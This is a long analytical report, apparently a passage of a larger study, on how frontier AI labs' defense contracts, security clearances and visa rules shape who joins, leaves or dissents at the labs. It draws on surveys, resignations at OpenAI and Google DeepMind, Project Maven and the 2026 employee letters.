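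Donovan, a former White House official for research security, uses the case to argue that a researcher who is refused government funding because of her foreign ties still has her idea, and now has a reason to offer it to someone else. The same is true of an engineer who spends three years at a frontier lab and then loses her access.

The case shows that exclusion can give a rival country a very capable person. It doesn't show how often that happens, because scientists who lost their clearances and stayed in the United States to teach have been forgotten. Nor does it show that China would have lacked missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied it with rockets and designs in the late 1950s. Supporters of restrictions can point to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen and who gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb while working at Los Alamos.

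Qian was a Chinese citizen with a security clearance, which non-citizens can no longer get. The nearest modern equivalent is a Chinese researcher at a frontier lab who knows its most valuable methods but has not seen anything classified.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Department of Energy already restricts foreign researchers at its national laboratories, which do both nuclear weapons work and open science. Its March 2026 order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, covers access to unclassified work, so it resembles the rules some officials want for frontier labs.

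The order bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), from nuclear weapons plants, and from sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion. The ban comes from a defense law passed in December 2024. It exempts areas open to the public but not green-card holders. The Energy Secretary or the head of the nuclear weapons agency can waive it for an individual, but must certify to Congress that admitting the person serves national security. A Chinese citizen with a green card who works at OpenAI would need a waiver to help install software at Los Alamos, even for unclassified work.

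Elsewhere, the department decides case by case. For a Chinese citizen who wants access to a restricted technology at another laboratory, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory checks whether the technology is on the department's list of restricted areas.
2. The head of the local field office must agree to pursue the request. If he refuses, it ends there.
3. The laboratory explains in writing how the United States would benefit.
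4. Counterintelligence staff vet the applicant. The department recommends submitting the request 45 days before the start date.
5. An under secretary or a deputy makes the final decision, and any approval lasts at most two years.

The order also bars a citizen of a listed country from directly supervising a contractor employee who holds a clearance, unless a senior official grants a waiver. A frontier lab that adopted this rule might have to move some cleared engineers to new managers.

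The laboratories still admit many Chinese citizens. In fiscal 2025 the department recorded about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs held by Chinese nationals, according to IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. Adding these figures together would not give the number of people, because one scientist can make several visits or use a facility every week.

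Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited the numbers in a June 2026 letter and called them "a systemic exposure" of the laboratories to an adversary. In March 2025 they had introduced the GATE Act, which would restrict access for citizens of adversarial countries across the laboratory system. In January 2026 they and nine other senators wrote that vetting was insufficient and could overwhelm the department's counterintelligence screeners, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

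The point about capacity is serious, and a ban needs far fewer screeners. But the senators' figures measure access, not theft. A case for a ban would need to compare what the laboratories lose to theft with what Chinese scientists contribute to their research.

Much of the science at the open national laboratories is published in journals, so a spy gains less there than at a frontier lab that keeps its methods secret. That strengthens the case for banning Chinese citizens from frontier labs, but a ban could also remove people central to their work. At the weapons laboratories, the same ban removes few researchers because most jobs there already require a clearance.

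It is too early to tell whether such rules drive researchers away, because the fiscal 2025 figures end six months before the order took effect. Later counts may fall, but they will not distinguish scientists the department refused from those who left by choice, and they will not include anyone who decided not to apply.

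## Who joins and who leaves labs that take defense work

A lab's staff can change in three ways after it takes defense work. Clearance and citizenship rules make some people ineligible for certain jobs. Other people self-select out, by leaving or deciding not to join, because they object to the work or its terms. The lab may also start to recruit different people, such as former intelligence officers.

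Headcounts cannot separate these causes, as at the Energy Department's laboratories. Suppose 475 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are US citizens, and it hires 50 cleared engineers for government contracts. The citizen share rises from 47.5 to 50 percent, although nobody has resigned or turned down an offer. Evidence of self-selection has to come from AI workers' views on military work and the reasons they give for changing jobs.

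### What AI workers think of military work

The most detailed survey is CSET's *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies in six metropolitan areas and received 160 responses. It asked how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. About 38 percent were positive, 40 percent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. Only 7 percent felt extremely negative.

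Respondents' willingness to work on a contract varied widely with the type of project. Each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer might bid on. Of the 21 people whose contract was for predicting extreme weather to help US disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Of the 19 whose contract was for headsets that would make US soldiers more effective in battle, eight (42 percent) were willing. Because this group was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 64 percent.

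Few respondents said they would resign if their employer bid on the contract. Those who objected mostly said they would avoid the project or raise concerns with a superior. Past concerns about the Pentagon had most often affected where people chose to work and which projects they took. This suggests that many objectors never apply to defense suppliers, so they would not be counted in those companies' resignations.

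In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, US citizens were slightly more likely to be positive about defense work and non-citizens tended to be neutral, but the sample included too few non-citizens to be confident of the difference. People who felt positive about defense work were more likely than those who felt negative to name clearance requirements as a drawback. One respondent, who might otherwise have been happy to help the military, objected to the access rules and would have been more willing if international researchers could take part.

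RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, ran a larger survey in 2021. About 1 percent of the people it contacted replied, giving it 1,178 responses from software engineers who had graduated from top universities, worked at large Silicon Valley companies or worked for defense contractors. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* explains that RAND asked how comfortable people were with particular military uses of AI, which is different from asking whether they would work on them. Most were comfortable with uses such as disaster relief and supply chains, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised.

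*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to work on military logistics.

All three surveys predate the arrival of general-purpose models on classified networks, so they do not show how researchers feel about training a model without knowing how the Pentagon will use it. In 2020 an engineer could volunteer for the weather project and avoid the headset project. A researcher who trains Gemini or GPT today works on one model that the Pentagon can use for either purpose, and she may never learn which.

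Newer surveys do not fill the gap. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 researchers, most of them at universities, who answered in summer 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, 10.6 percent gave answers that the team classed as malicious use, and one of these answers mentioned armed forces. These answers concern the technology and do not show which jobs the researchers would refuse.

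*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found moderate differences between countries in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, but the respondents were members of the public. SmarterX's *62% Say Anthropic Is Right to Defy the Pentagon on AI Safety* reports an informal poll of 91 podcast listeners, who may have had no connection to a lab. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) still cites CSET's 2020 findings on AI professionals, which suggests that little newer research has replaced them.

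### Resignations at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*). Sam Altman soon admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed" (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash*).

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, announced her resignation on March 7. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got," according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). She also wrote that AI has an important role in national security and that she had "deep respect" for Altman. *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski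 Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* (Outlook Business) described her objection as a governance concern. She might have stayed if OpenAI had negotiated more slowly and obtained firmer limits, so her case is poor evidence that people leave because they oppose defense work itself.

Reuters called her head of robotics and consumer hardware, while Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) described her as a member of technical staff. The Next Web (2026) reported that in 16 months she had built up a laboratory where about 100 people collected data to train a robotic arm. Her departure was a serious loss to that project, but she was not on the teams that train OpenAI's language models.

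Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, had left OpenAI for Anthropic a few days earlier. The Wall Street Journal article reposted in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage* (Low, 2026) presents his move as one of the resignations over values. Schwarzer praised Anthropic's values, talent and "research taste," said he looked forward to rejoining people he trusted, and wanted to return to hands-on research. The quoted parts of his post do not mention the Pentagon. The timing suggests a connection, but he may have decided to leave before OpenAI signed anything.

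Google signed a classified agreement in late April that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose." Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over it. His public account had drawn wide attention by mid-July, when the OECD covered it in *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The OECD entry says the contract has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner's more exact account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), reports that the contract does mention both. It says the AI "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but he considers that language non-binding.

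Turner had been thinking about leaving since February, when he realized that Google would probably sign the agreement. He believes he would have stayed a few more months if it had not, so the agreement may have only hastened his departure. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his account.

He knew of only one other person who had quit over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android, told colleagues that his resignation had become "unavoidable" after Google let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Mayrhofer also objected to what he saw as Google's retreat from its environmental and ethical commitments, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

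More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against classified contracts, but only two resignations are known. Others may have left without saying why, or may still be looking for another job. Still, the low number fits CSET's finding that few objectors would resign.

Turner guessed that Google would not care about losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but that losing ten people it could hardly replace might change its mind. He hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would use that leverage. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in court but stayed at Google after it signed.

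### Yao Shunyu and other mixed motives

Yao Shunyu, the researcher who left Anthropic for Google, attributes about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China, particularly a public announcement that called it an "adversarial nation" (Yao, 2025, *My infant year as an AI researcher*). He believed that most of his colleagues also disagreed with the statement. The other 60 percent of his decision mostly involved internal information he could not share. He also wanted to see how a different lab worked, since Anthropic was his first job in AI.

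Yao resigned in September 2025, five months before the Pentagon dispute. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) still listed him at Google DeepMind on June 10, about six weeks after Google's classified agreement became public. This suggests that a researcher can be more likely to leave a lab over its public statements about his country than over its defense contracts, though it does not mean Yao approved of the agreement.

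Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but some employees still resigned on principle. Jacob Coxon told Axios that he quit over AI safety in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left in February, partly because the company had changed a long-standing safety policy.

Some of the best-known departures had no stated link to defense work. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described both moves as part of the competition for researchers. Shazeer went from one Pentagon supplier to another. DeepMind staff also complained of late models and the loss of prominent colleagues, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).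 Counting all of Google's departures that year as protests against the Pentagon would greatly overstate how much defense work drove people to leave.

### Recruits from the defense world

A lab that cannot wait eight months for a clearance has to recruit people who have worked for the government or its contractors. The jobs labs advertise for them mostly involve deploying models and working with customers. Fewer move into research. One who did is Bob McGrew, an early engineer at Palantir, which makes data software for intelligence agencies and the military. He later joined OpenAI and became its chief research officer before leaving in 2024.

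In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned McGrew and three serving technology executives as lieutenant colonels. The executives were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. All four joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time on technology.

The commissions show that senior people at two frontier labs were willing to associate themselves publicly with the military. None of the four changed employer, so the commissions did not bring the labs any new staff. They may have made some applicants more interested in joining and discouraged others, but the decisions of four senior volunteers do not show what their companies' engineers thought.

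Job advertisements from outside the labs give a rough measure of demand. In the first quarter of 2026, 88 postings for cleared workers on ClearanceJobs mentioned Anthropic or skills related to its products, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department*. The article takes this as a sign that contractors kept using Claude despite the Pentagon's efforts to stop them. But the Pentagon did not formally label Anthropic a supply-chain risk until early March, about two-thirds of the way through the quarter. The postings also show which skills employers wanted, not which labs cleared workers preferred.

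### What the turnover figures can test

Before Anthropic gave the Pentagon its final answer, Fortune (2026) suggested that if the company gave in, it could lose the trust of researchers who had joined for its promises of responsibility. If so, refusing should have helped it keep and attract staff. The Wall Street Journal article made that argument in March, citing figures from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that when Meta offered researchers huge pay packages in the summer of 2025, Anthropic lost two employees to Meta and OpenAI lost "several dozen."

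Those departures happened more than six months before the Pentagon dispute, so the dispute cannot have caused them. Amodei also had an obvious interest in the comparison, and he gave no headcounts, even though OpenAI had more employees who could leave.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, published a broader comparison in 2025. It estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, about 11 percent of Anthropic's staff and 20 percent of Meta's would leave each year. These figures also predate the dispute, but they are useful as a baseline. No lab has published the data needed for a proper test, which would compare the same labs' exits and accepted job offers before and after February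 2026 and separate people who could have joined a cleared team from those who could not.

### A model of selection

Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers object to its defense work, a somewhat larger share than CSET's survey would suggest. Each year 20 percent of the objectors and 10 percent of the others leave, a gap roughly equal to the one between Meta's and Anthropic's turnover. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, and 30 percent of its recruits are objectors, as before.

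Each year's number of objectors is then:

objectors who stay + (number of recruits × objectors' share of recruits)

Consider a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 300 of whom object to defense work. In the first year, 60 objectors and 70 others leave, and the lab hires 130 replacements, 39 of them objectors. It then has 279 objectors, or 27.9 percent of its staff. If the same departure and hiring rates continue, the share falls to 24.7 percent after three years.

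The assumptions vary across the table, but the others always leave at 10 percent a year. In the last column, the lab grows its staff by half each year, so it recruits many more people than it loses.

| Objectors who leave each year | Objectors among recruits | Objectors after three years, constant size | Objectors after three years, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 24.7% | 27.4% |
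| 10% | 10% | 24.6% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 18.4% | 12.1% |

At a lab of constant size, doubling the objectors' exit rate has almost the same effect as cutting their share of recruits from 30 to 10 percent. At a growing lab, recruitment matters far more, because most of the staff three years later will have joined during that time. The frontier labs have been growing quickly, so a change in who applies could transform the staff's views even if nobody resigns, and those views could stay almost the same despite a few well-publicized resignations.

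The table's recruitment assumption is strong. If the number of other recruits stayed the same, about three-quarters of the objectors who would have joined would have to stay away for objectors' share of recruits to fall to 10 percent. But even if only half stayed away, their share of the growing lab would fall to about 20 percent after three years, a much larger drop than the doubled exit rate produces.

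The result also depends on how long the objectors' exit rate stays high. If it doubled for one year after a controversial contract and then returned to normal, objectors would still make up 28.3 percent of the constant-size lab after three years. The model treats people's views as fixed, although some objectors may get used to defense work and some of their colleagues may turn against it.

A lab's hiring choices could produce the same result as self-selection. A lab that hired mainly from Palantir and the NSA would probably recruit fewer people who object to defense work, even if just as many applied. A researcher would need records of applications and declined offers, as well as the list of people who joined, to find out which had happened.

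### Why most people stay

Pay is one reason a lab's defense policy may not change its staff very much. Coxon attracted attention partly because he gave up equity that most people in his position would have waited two months to collect. Turner feared that Google could break up a group of senior objectors by offering a few of them $15 million each to stay. In December 2025, OpenAI ended the waiting period before new employees' stock began to vest. It did so to compete with Meta's offers, but the change also made it cheaper for new employees to quit on principle.

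Anthropic's staff turned down very large offers from Meta, which suggests that many of them valued something besides money. They may have valued the company's ethics, or the quality of its research and the colleagues Schwarzer wrote about. These reasons are hard to separate, because a lab with a good reputation attracts good researchers, who then attract others.

Researchers who object to defense work also have few other labs to move to. By mid-2026 Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection had all made agreements with the Pentagon, and an official described them as supporting "all lawful use cases." Meta's models are also available to defense users. Anthropic still wants classified work, and the NSA uses its Mythos model. A researcher can choose a lab whose terms for defense work she prefers, but she would probably have to leave the frontier labs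 to avoid such work altogether.

Employees may also lose the option of moving to a lab with different terms for defense work. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, with limited waivers for pressing needs, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. If every supplier accepts the same terms, objectors will have less reason to switch labs. Some would stay despite their objections, and others would leave the industry, as Turner did at least for a time.

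Many lab employees want defense work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in March 2026, after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, many people at the company or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been "within inches" of a deal and pressed him to reopen talks. They wanted an agreement that would satisfy both sides, and may not have accepted one without Anthropic's limits. They would still not count as objectors in the model above, although they worked for or advised the company that had refused.

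Foreign birth does not predict who will object. Sankar, one of the four new Army Reserve officers, immigrated as a child, and thousands of immigrants joined the armed forces through the quick-citizenship program. Citizenship was a strong incentive, so their numbers do not measure enthusiasm for military work, but they do show that many foreign nationals were willing to do it when the rules allowed. A Taiwanese or Ukrainian engineer may have more personal reasons than most Americans to want a strong US military, yet she could not join a lab's cleared team on a work visa. A headcount of that team would not separate people who were ineligible from people who objected to the work.

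## How clearances and secrecy affect internal dissent

An employee who objects to her lab's defense work can stay and try to change the company's policy. She will need colleagues to join her, and they are most likely to succeed if they know how the customer uses their product, can discuss it freely, and are hard to replace or punish. Classified work affects each of these conditions. The clearest comparison is at Google, where staff protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018 and won, then tried again in 2026 and lost.

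### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage under Project Maven. Google said its software would handle unclassified data. Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until February 2018, when questions spread on internal message boards, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran the division, told staff the deal was worth $9 million. According to later reports, Google expected $15 million at first and as much as $250 million eventually.

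Nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap," a feature that would isolate a customer's data on separate hardware. Google needed it to compete for more sensitive military work. Other engineers could have built it, since it wasn't technically difficult, but executives postponed it or reduced its scope (Bloomberg's sources differ on which). News of the refusal spread and encouraged a much larger protest.

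In April about 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of full-time staff, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war," according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* reports that the number of signatures later passed 4,600 and that at least 13 people resigned. On June 1 Greene told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Within a week Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. It continued to seek other Pentagon business, and Palantir and other contractors took over the Maven work.

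### The letters of 2026

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees at Google and OpenAI feared that their companies would accept the terms Anthropic was refusing. The table compares their letters with the one about Maven.

| Letter | Signatories | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Pichai about Maven, April 2018 | About 4,000, later more than 4,600 | Leave Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse |
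| To Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, February 2026 | About 250 Google AI staff | No surveillance of Americans, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight | Google signed in April without binding limits |
| "We Will Not Be Divided," February 2026 | Nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI | Both companies should refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | OpenAI signed, then added limits on surveillance; Google signed in April |
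| To Pichai about classified work, April 2026 | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse all classified work | Google signed the same day |

Alex Turner, the DeepMind safety researcher who later resigned, organized the letter to Dean. He says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that 250 people signed it; The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported more than 100 signatures early on. The joint letter started with nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and Fortune (2026) put the later total at nearly 900. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

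OpenAI's critics won a partial concession over its Pentagon deal. CEO Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company would add terms to prevent domestic surveillance of Americans and to stop intelligence agencies such as the NSA from relying on its services, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). But he would not give staff a say over particular operations. Referring to the strike on Iran and the invasion of Venezuela, he told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

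More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents at Google signed the April letter urging its CEO to reject a classified military AI contract, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. that day, Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. The company did not tell its employees, who learned of the deal from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

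### What staff can see

Maven's opponents knew they were opposing a program to find objects in drone footage. The 2026 agreement covers any lawful purpose on networks that most Google employees will never see. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organizer said in a statement that AFP reported. According to The Next Web, the signatories argued that harmful uses could occur without their knowing or being able to stop them.

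Opponents therefore asked Google in 2026 to refuse all classified contracts. If staff cannot check whether the Pentagon respects a limit, the only promise they can verify is that the company will not take part at all. Turner did not think a complete refusal was the right line to draw, but he signed because he preferred it to having no line. The demand would cost Google far more than the one employees made in 2018, because it meant staying out of a whole market instead of giving up one small contract.

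A general contract can also bypass a company's own ethics review. Turner credits Google for ceasing to bid on a drone contract, apparently after such a review. The purpose of a drone contract is obvious from the start, but when a customer can use Gemini for anything lawful on its own network, reviewers may never learn of a use they would have rejected. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also gave up any right to veto operational decisions and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

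Uncleared staff learn some of what they aren't told at work through leaks to the press. *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (Allyn, 2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and to identify targets in Iran, but that NPR had not confirmed this. A lab's staff may have to organize around a report like that without knowing whether it is true. Classified information remains classified after a newspaper prints it, so a cleared colleague who knows the answer is not allowed to tell them.

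Turner proposed a way to keep employees partly informed without revealing secrets. His 25-page plan would have given Google's chief scientist a seven-seat review body that could delay a contract by up to ten days. A yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed whether management had overruled the body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the plan to senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. Anyone who audited classified uses for such a body would need a clearance, so non-citizens could not do those audits.

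### Talking to colleagues

In late February, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disliked employees organizing in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about the letter to Dean.

An engineer on a cleared team cannot freely organize coworkers around classified work she objects to, because she may not discuss it even with a cleared colleague unless he needs the information for his job. She can still sign a public letter about military AI in general, but she cannot tell the other signatories about any classified work that led her to sign.

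The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" argues that the Pentagon was already exploiting isolation between companies by making each one worry that its rivals would yield. The letter says this tactic would fail once employees knew their counterparts' positions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Classification creates the same isolation inside a single company.

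Google has made internal discussion harder by means other than classification. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen people after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. According to the researcher whom Beatrice Nolan interviewed, some DeepMind staff had not heard of the April 2026 letter.

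### Who is hard to replace

Clearances could in theory give protesters leverage that the nine engineers of 2018 lacked. A first Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, and labs are not allowed to clear spare staff in advance. If ten cleared engineers quit together, a classified customer might go without support for months unless the lab could recruit people who already held clearances.

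Cleared engineers are less likely to dissent, since many chose the work after careers in government. The researchers who train the models have more bargaining power because they are harder for a lab to lose, but most of them never see what happens on a classified network. The employees with the best evidence are therefore mostly not the ones with the most bargaining power, and cleared employees are not allowed to share classified information with uncleared colleagues.

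Turner had hoped that Dean would use his bargaining power to stop the deal, but inferred from its weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave. Dean had left Google by early August, though no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

### Why Google gave way only once

Secrecy about the deal does not explain why the 2026 protest failed. In 2018, most employees found out about the deal five months after Google had signed it. In 2026, employees read about the negotiations in the press and objected before Google signed. OpenAI made concessions even though its agreement also covered classified networks.

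Fear of dismissal would help explain why so few people signed. Laura Nolan says layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers, and the anonymous DeepMind researcher also blames automation. Google's parent, Alphabet, had more than 180,000 employees at the end of 2024, so 1,000 signatures came from about half of 1 percent of its staff, a tenth of the share in 2018. But fear of dismissal is a better explanation for ordinary engineers than for leading AI researchers, whom rival labs were competing to hire.

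Changes in management and in the government's behavior are the better explanation. Google removed its pledge against weapons work from its AI principles in February 2025 and had been rebuilding its defense business for years. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was following the industry. The Pentagon had also punished Anthropic for refusing. Google risked much less in 2018, when it gave up a contract and lost some goodwill.

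The earlier protest still had some influence. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the employees' court brief had added to their doubts. Their reluctance may have delayed the agreement. Two episodes that differ in so many ways are too few to measure how much each factor mattered. Secrecy probably matters more after a contract begins, because staff need new information to organize another protest.

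### Losing a clearance

An employee with a clearance can lose more than her current job. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State, because of criminal convictions and past drinking problems, then removed him from his post. The federal board that hears civil servants' appeals decided that it had no authority to consider whether the denial was justified. An appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court sided with the board 5–3 in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The majority held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board could check little more than whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

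Under *Egan*, a judge may still hear a claim that the government violated the Constitution, for example by punishing an employee for her opinions. But the employee would have to prove the motive without asking the court to decide whether she was a security risk, which is hard if officials can also point to a foreign bank account or an unreported trip. A contractor's employee can get a hearing and an appeal within the government, but the lab can move her off classified work in the meantime. Without a clearance, she also cannot do the same kind of work for a rival.

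An employee who dissents may also put her colleagues' clearances at risk. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the cybersecurity agency CISA who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Trump also suspended clearances held by staff at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne, which said fewer than ten of its employees had one. Krebs resigned a week later. A lab with hundreds of cleared staff would have far more reason than SentinelOne to want a critic to keep quiet.

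The government is not publicly known to have revoked an AI lab employee's clearance because she objected to a program. The best-known historical case is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. In 1949 he chaired a committee that secretly advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons program, against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with the effort, and in December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance.

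A three-man board held a hearing the following spring. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, who had no clearances and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the decision four to one, but based its ruling on his character and his associations with communists. It ruled on June 29, 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired.

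Oppenheimer's opponents could use more than his policy advice against him, because he admitted lying to security officers about a wartime approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known most of the facts for years and had let him keep his access until he became an obstacle. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

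Oppenheimer lost his influence when officials revoked his clearance, but he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. An engineer whom an AI lab hired to work at Los Alamos might lose both. Few engineers, though, are prominent enough for officials to go to so much trouble to revoke their clearance.

### Secrecy after leaving

A cleared employee who resigns is still not free to explain herself. The nondisclosure agreement she signed binds her for life, and revealing classified information can be a crime. If she had access to sensitive compartmented information, she must also submit any writing that might touch on that information to the government for prepublication review before she publishes it or shows it to anyone who lacks authorization. If someone who had supported Gemini on a classified network wrote an essay like Turner's, it might have to go through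 this review.

The Supreme Court enforced a duty to submit writing for review before publication in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. Although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information, the Court let it take his profits. Reviewers may remove only classified material from a manuscript, but they can take months, and a dispute over a contract may have ended by then.

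Uncleared employees also sign restrictive agreements. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that in principle she is never allowed to criticize Google, and that people there feared retaliation. Google replied that it has safe channels for concerns and forbids retaliation, according to a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. A company can sue over such an agreement but cannot send a former employee to prison, so Liguori could take the risk of speaking.

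### Visas

Employees on US work visas have a different reason to be careful about dissenting. If a lab dismisses a researcher on an H-1B visa, she usually has up to 60 days to find another employer, change her status or leave the country. A well-known researcher could probably find a job in time, but the dismissal may do more harm to her green card application. If the government has not yet approved her employer's petition, a new employer generally has to start the process again, and she may lose her place in the queue.

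The government can also act against a visa holder even if her employer does nothing. In 2025 the State Department revoked the visas of foreign students who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism. In September of that year, a federal judge in Boston ruled that targeting non-citizens for such speech violated the First Amendment. The ruling supports a visa holder who wants to sign a letter against the Pentagon, but she might have to go to court to benefit from it.

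Most of a lab's staff face neither this threat nor the loss of a clearance. In the earlier example, 350 of the lab's 1,000 researchers are on work visas. If 50 of the citizens hold clearances, 600 people can protest without risking a visa or a clearance. DeepMind's London staff are also largely beyond the reach of US visa rules. Liguori, for example, is an Italian living in London, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). No published count shows how many signers of the 2026 letters were on US visas, or how many visa holders decided not to sign.

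### Reporting wrongdoing

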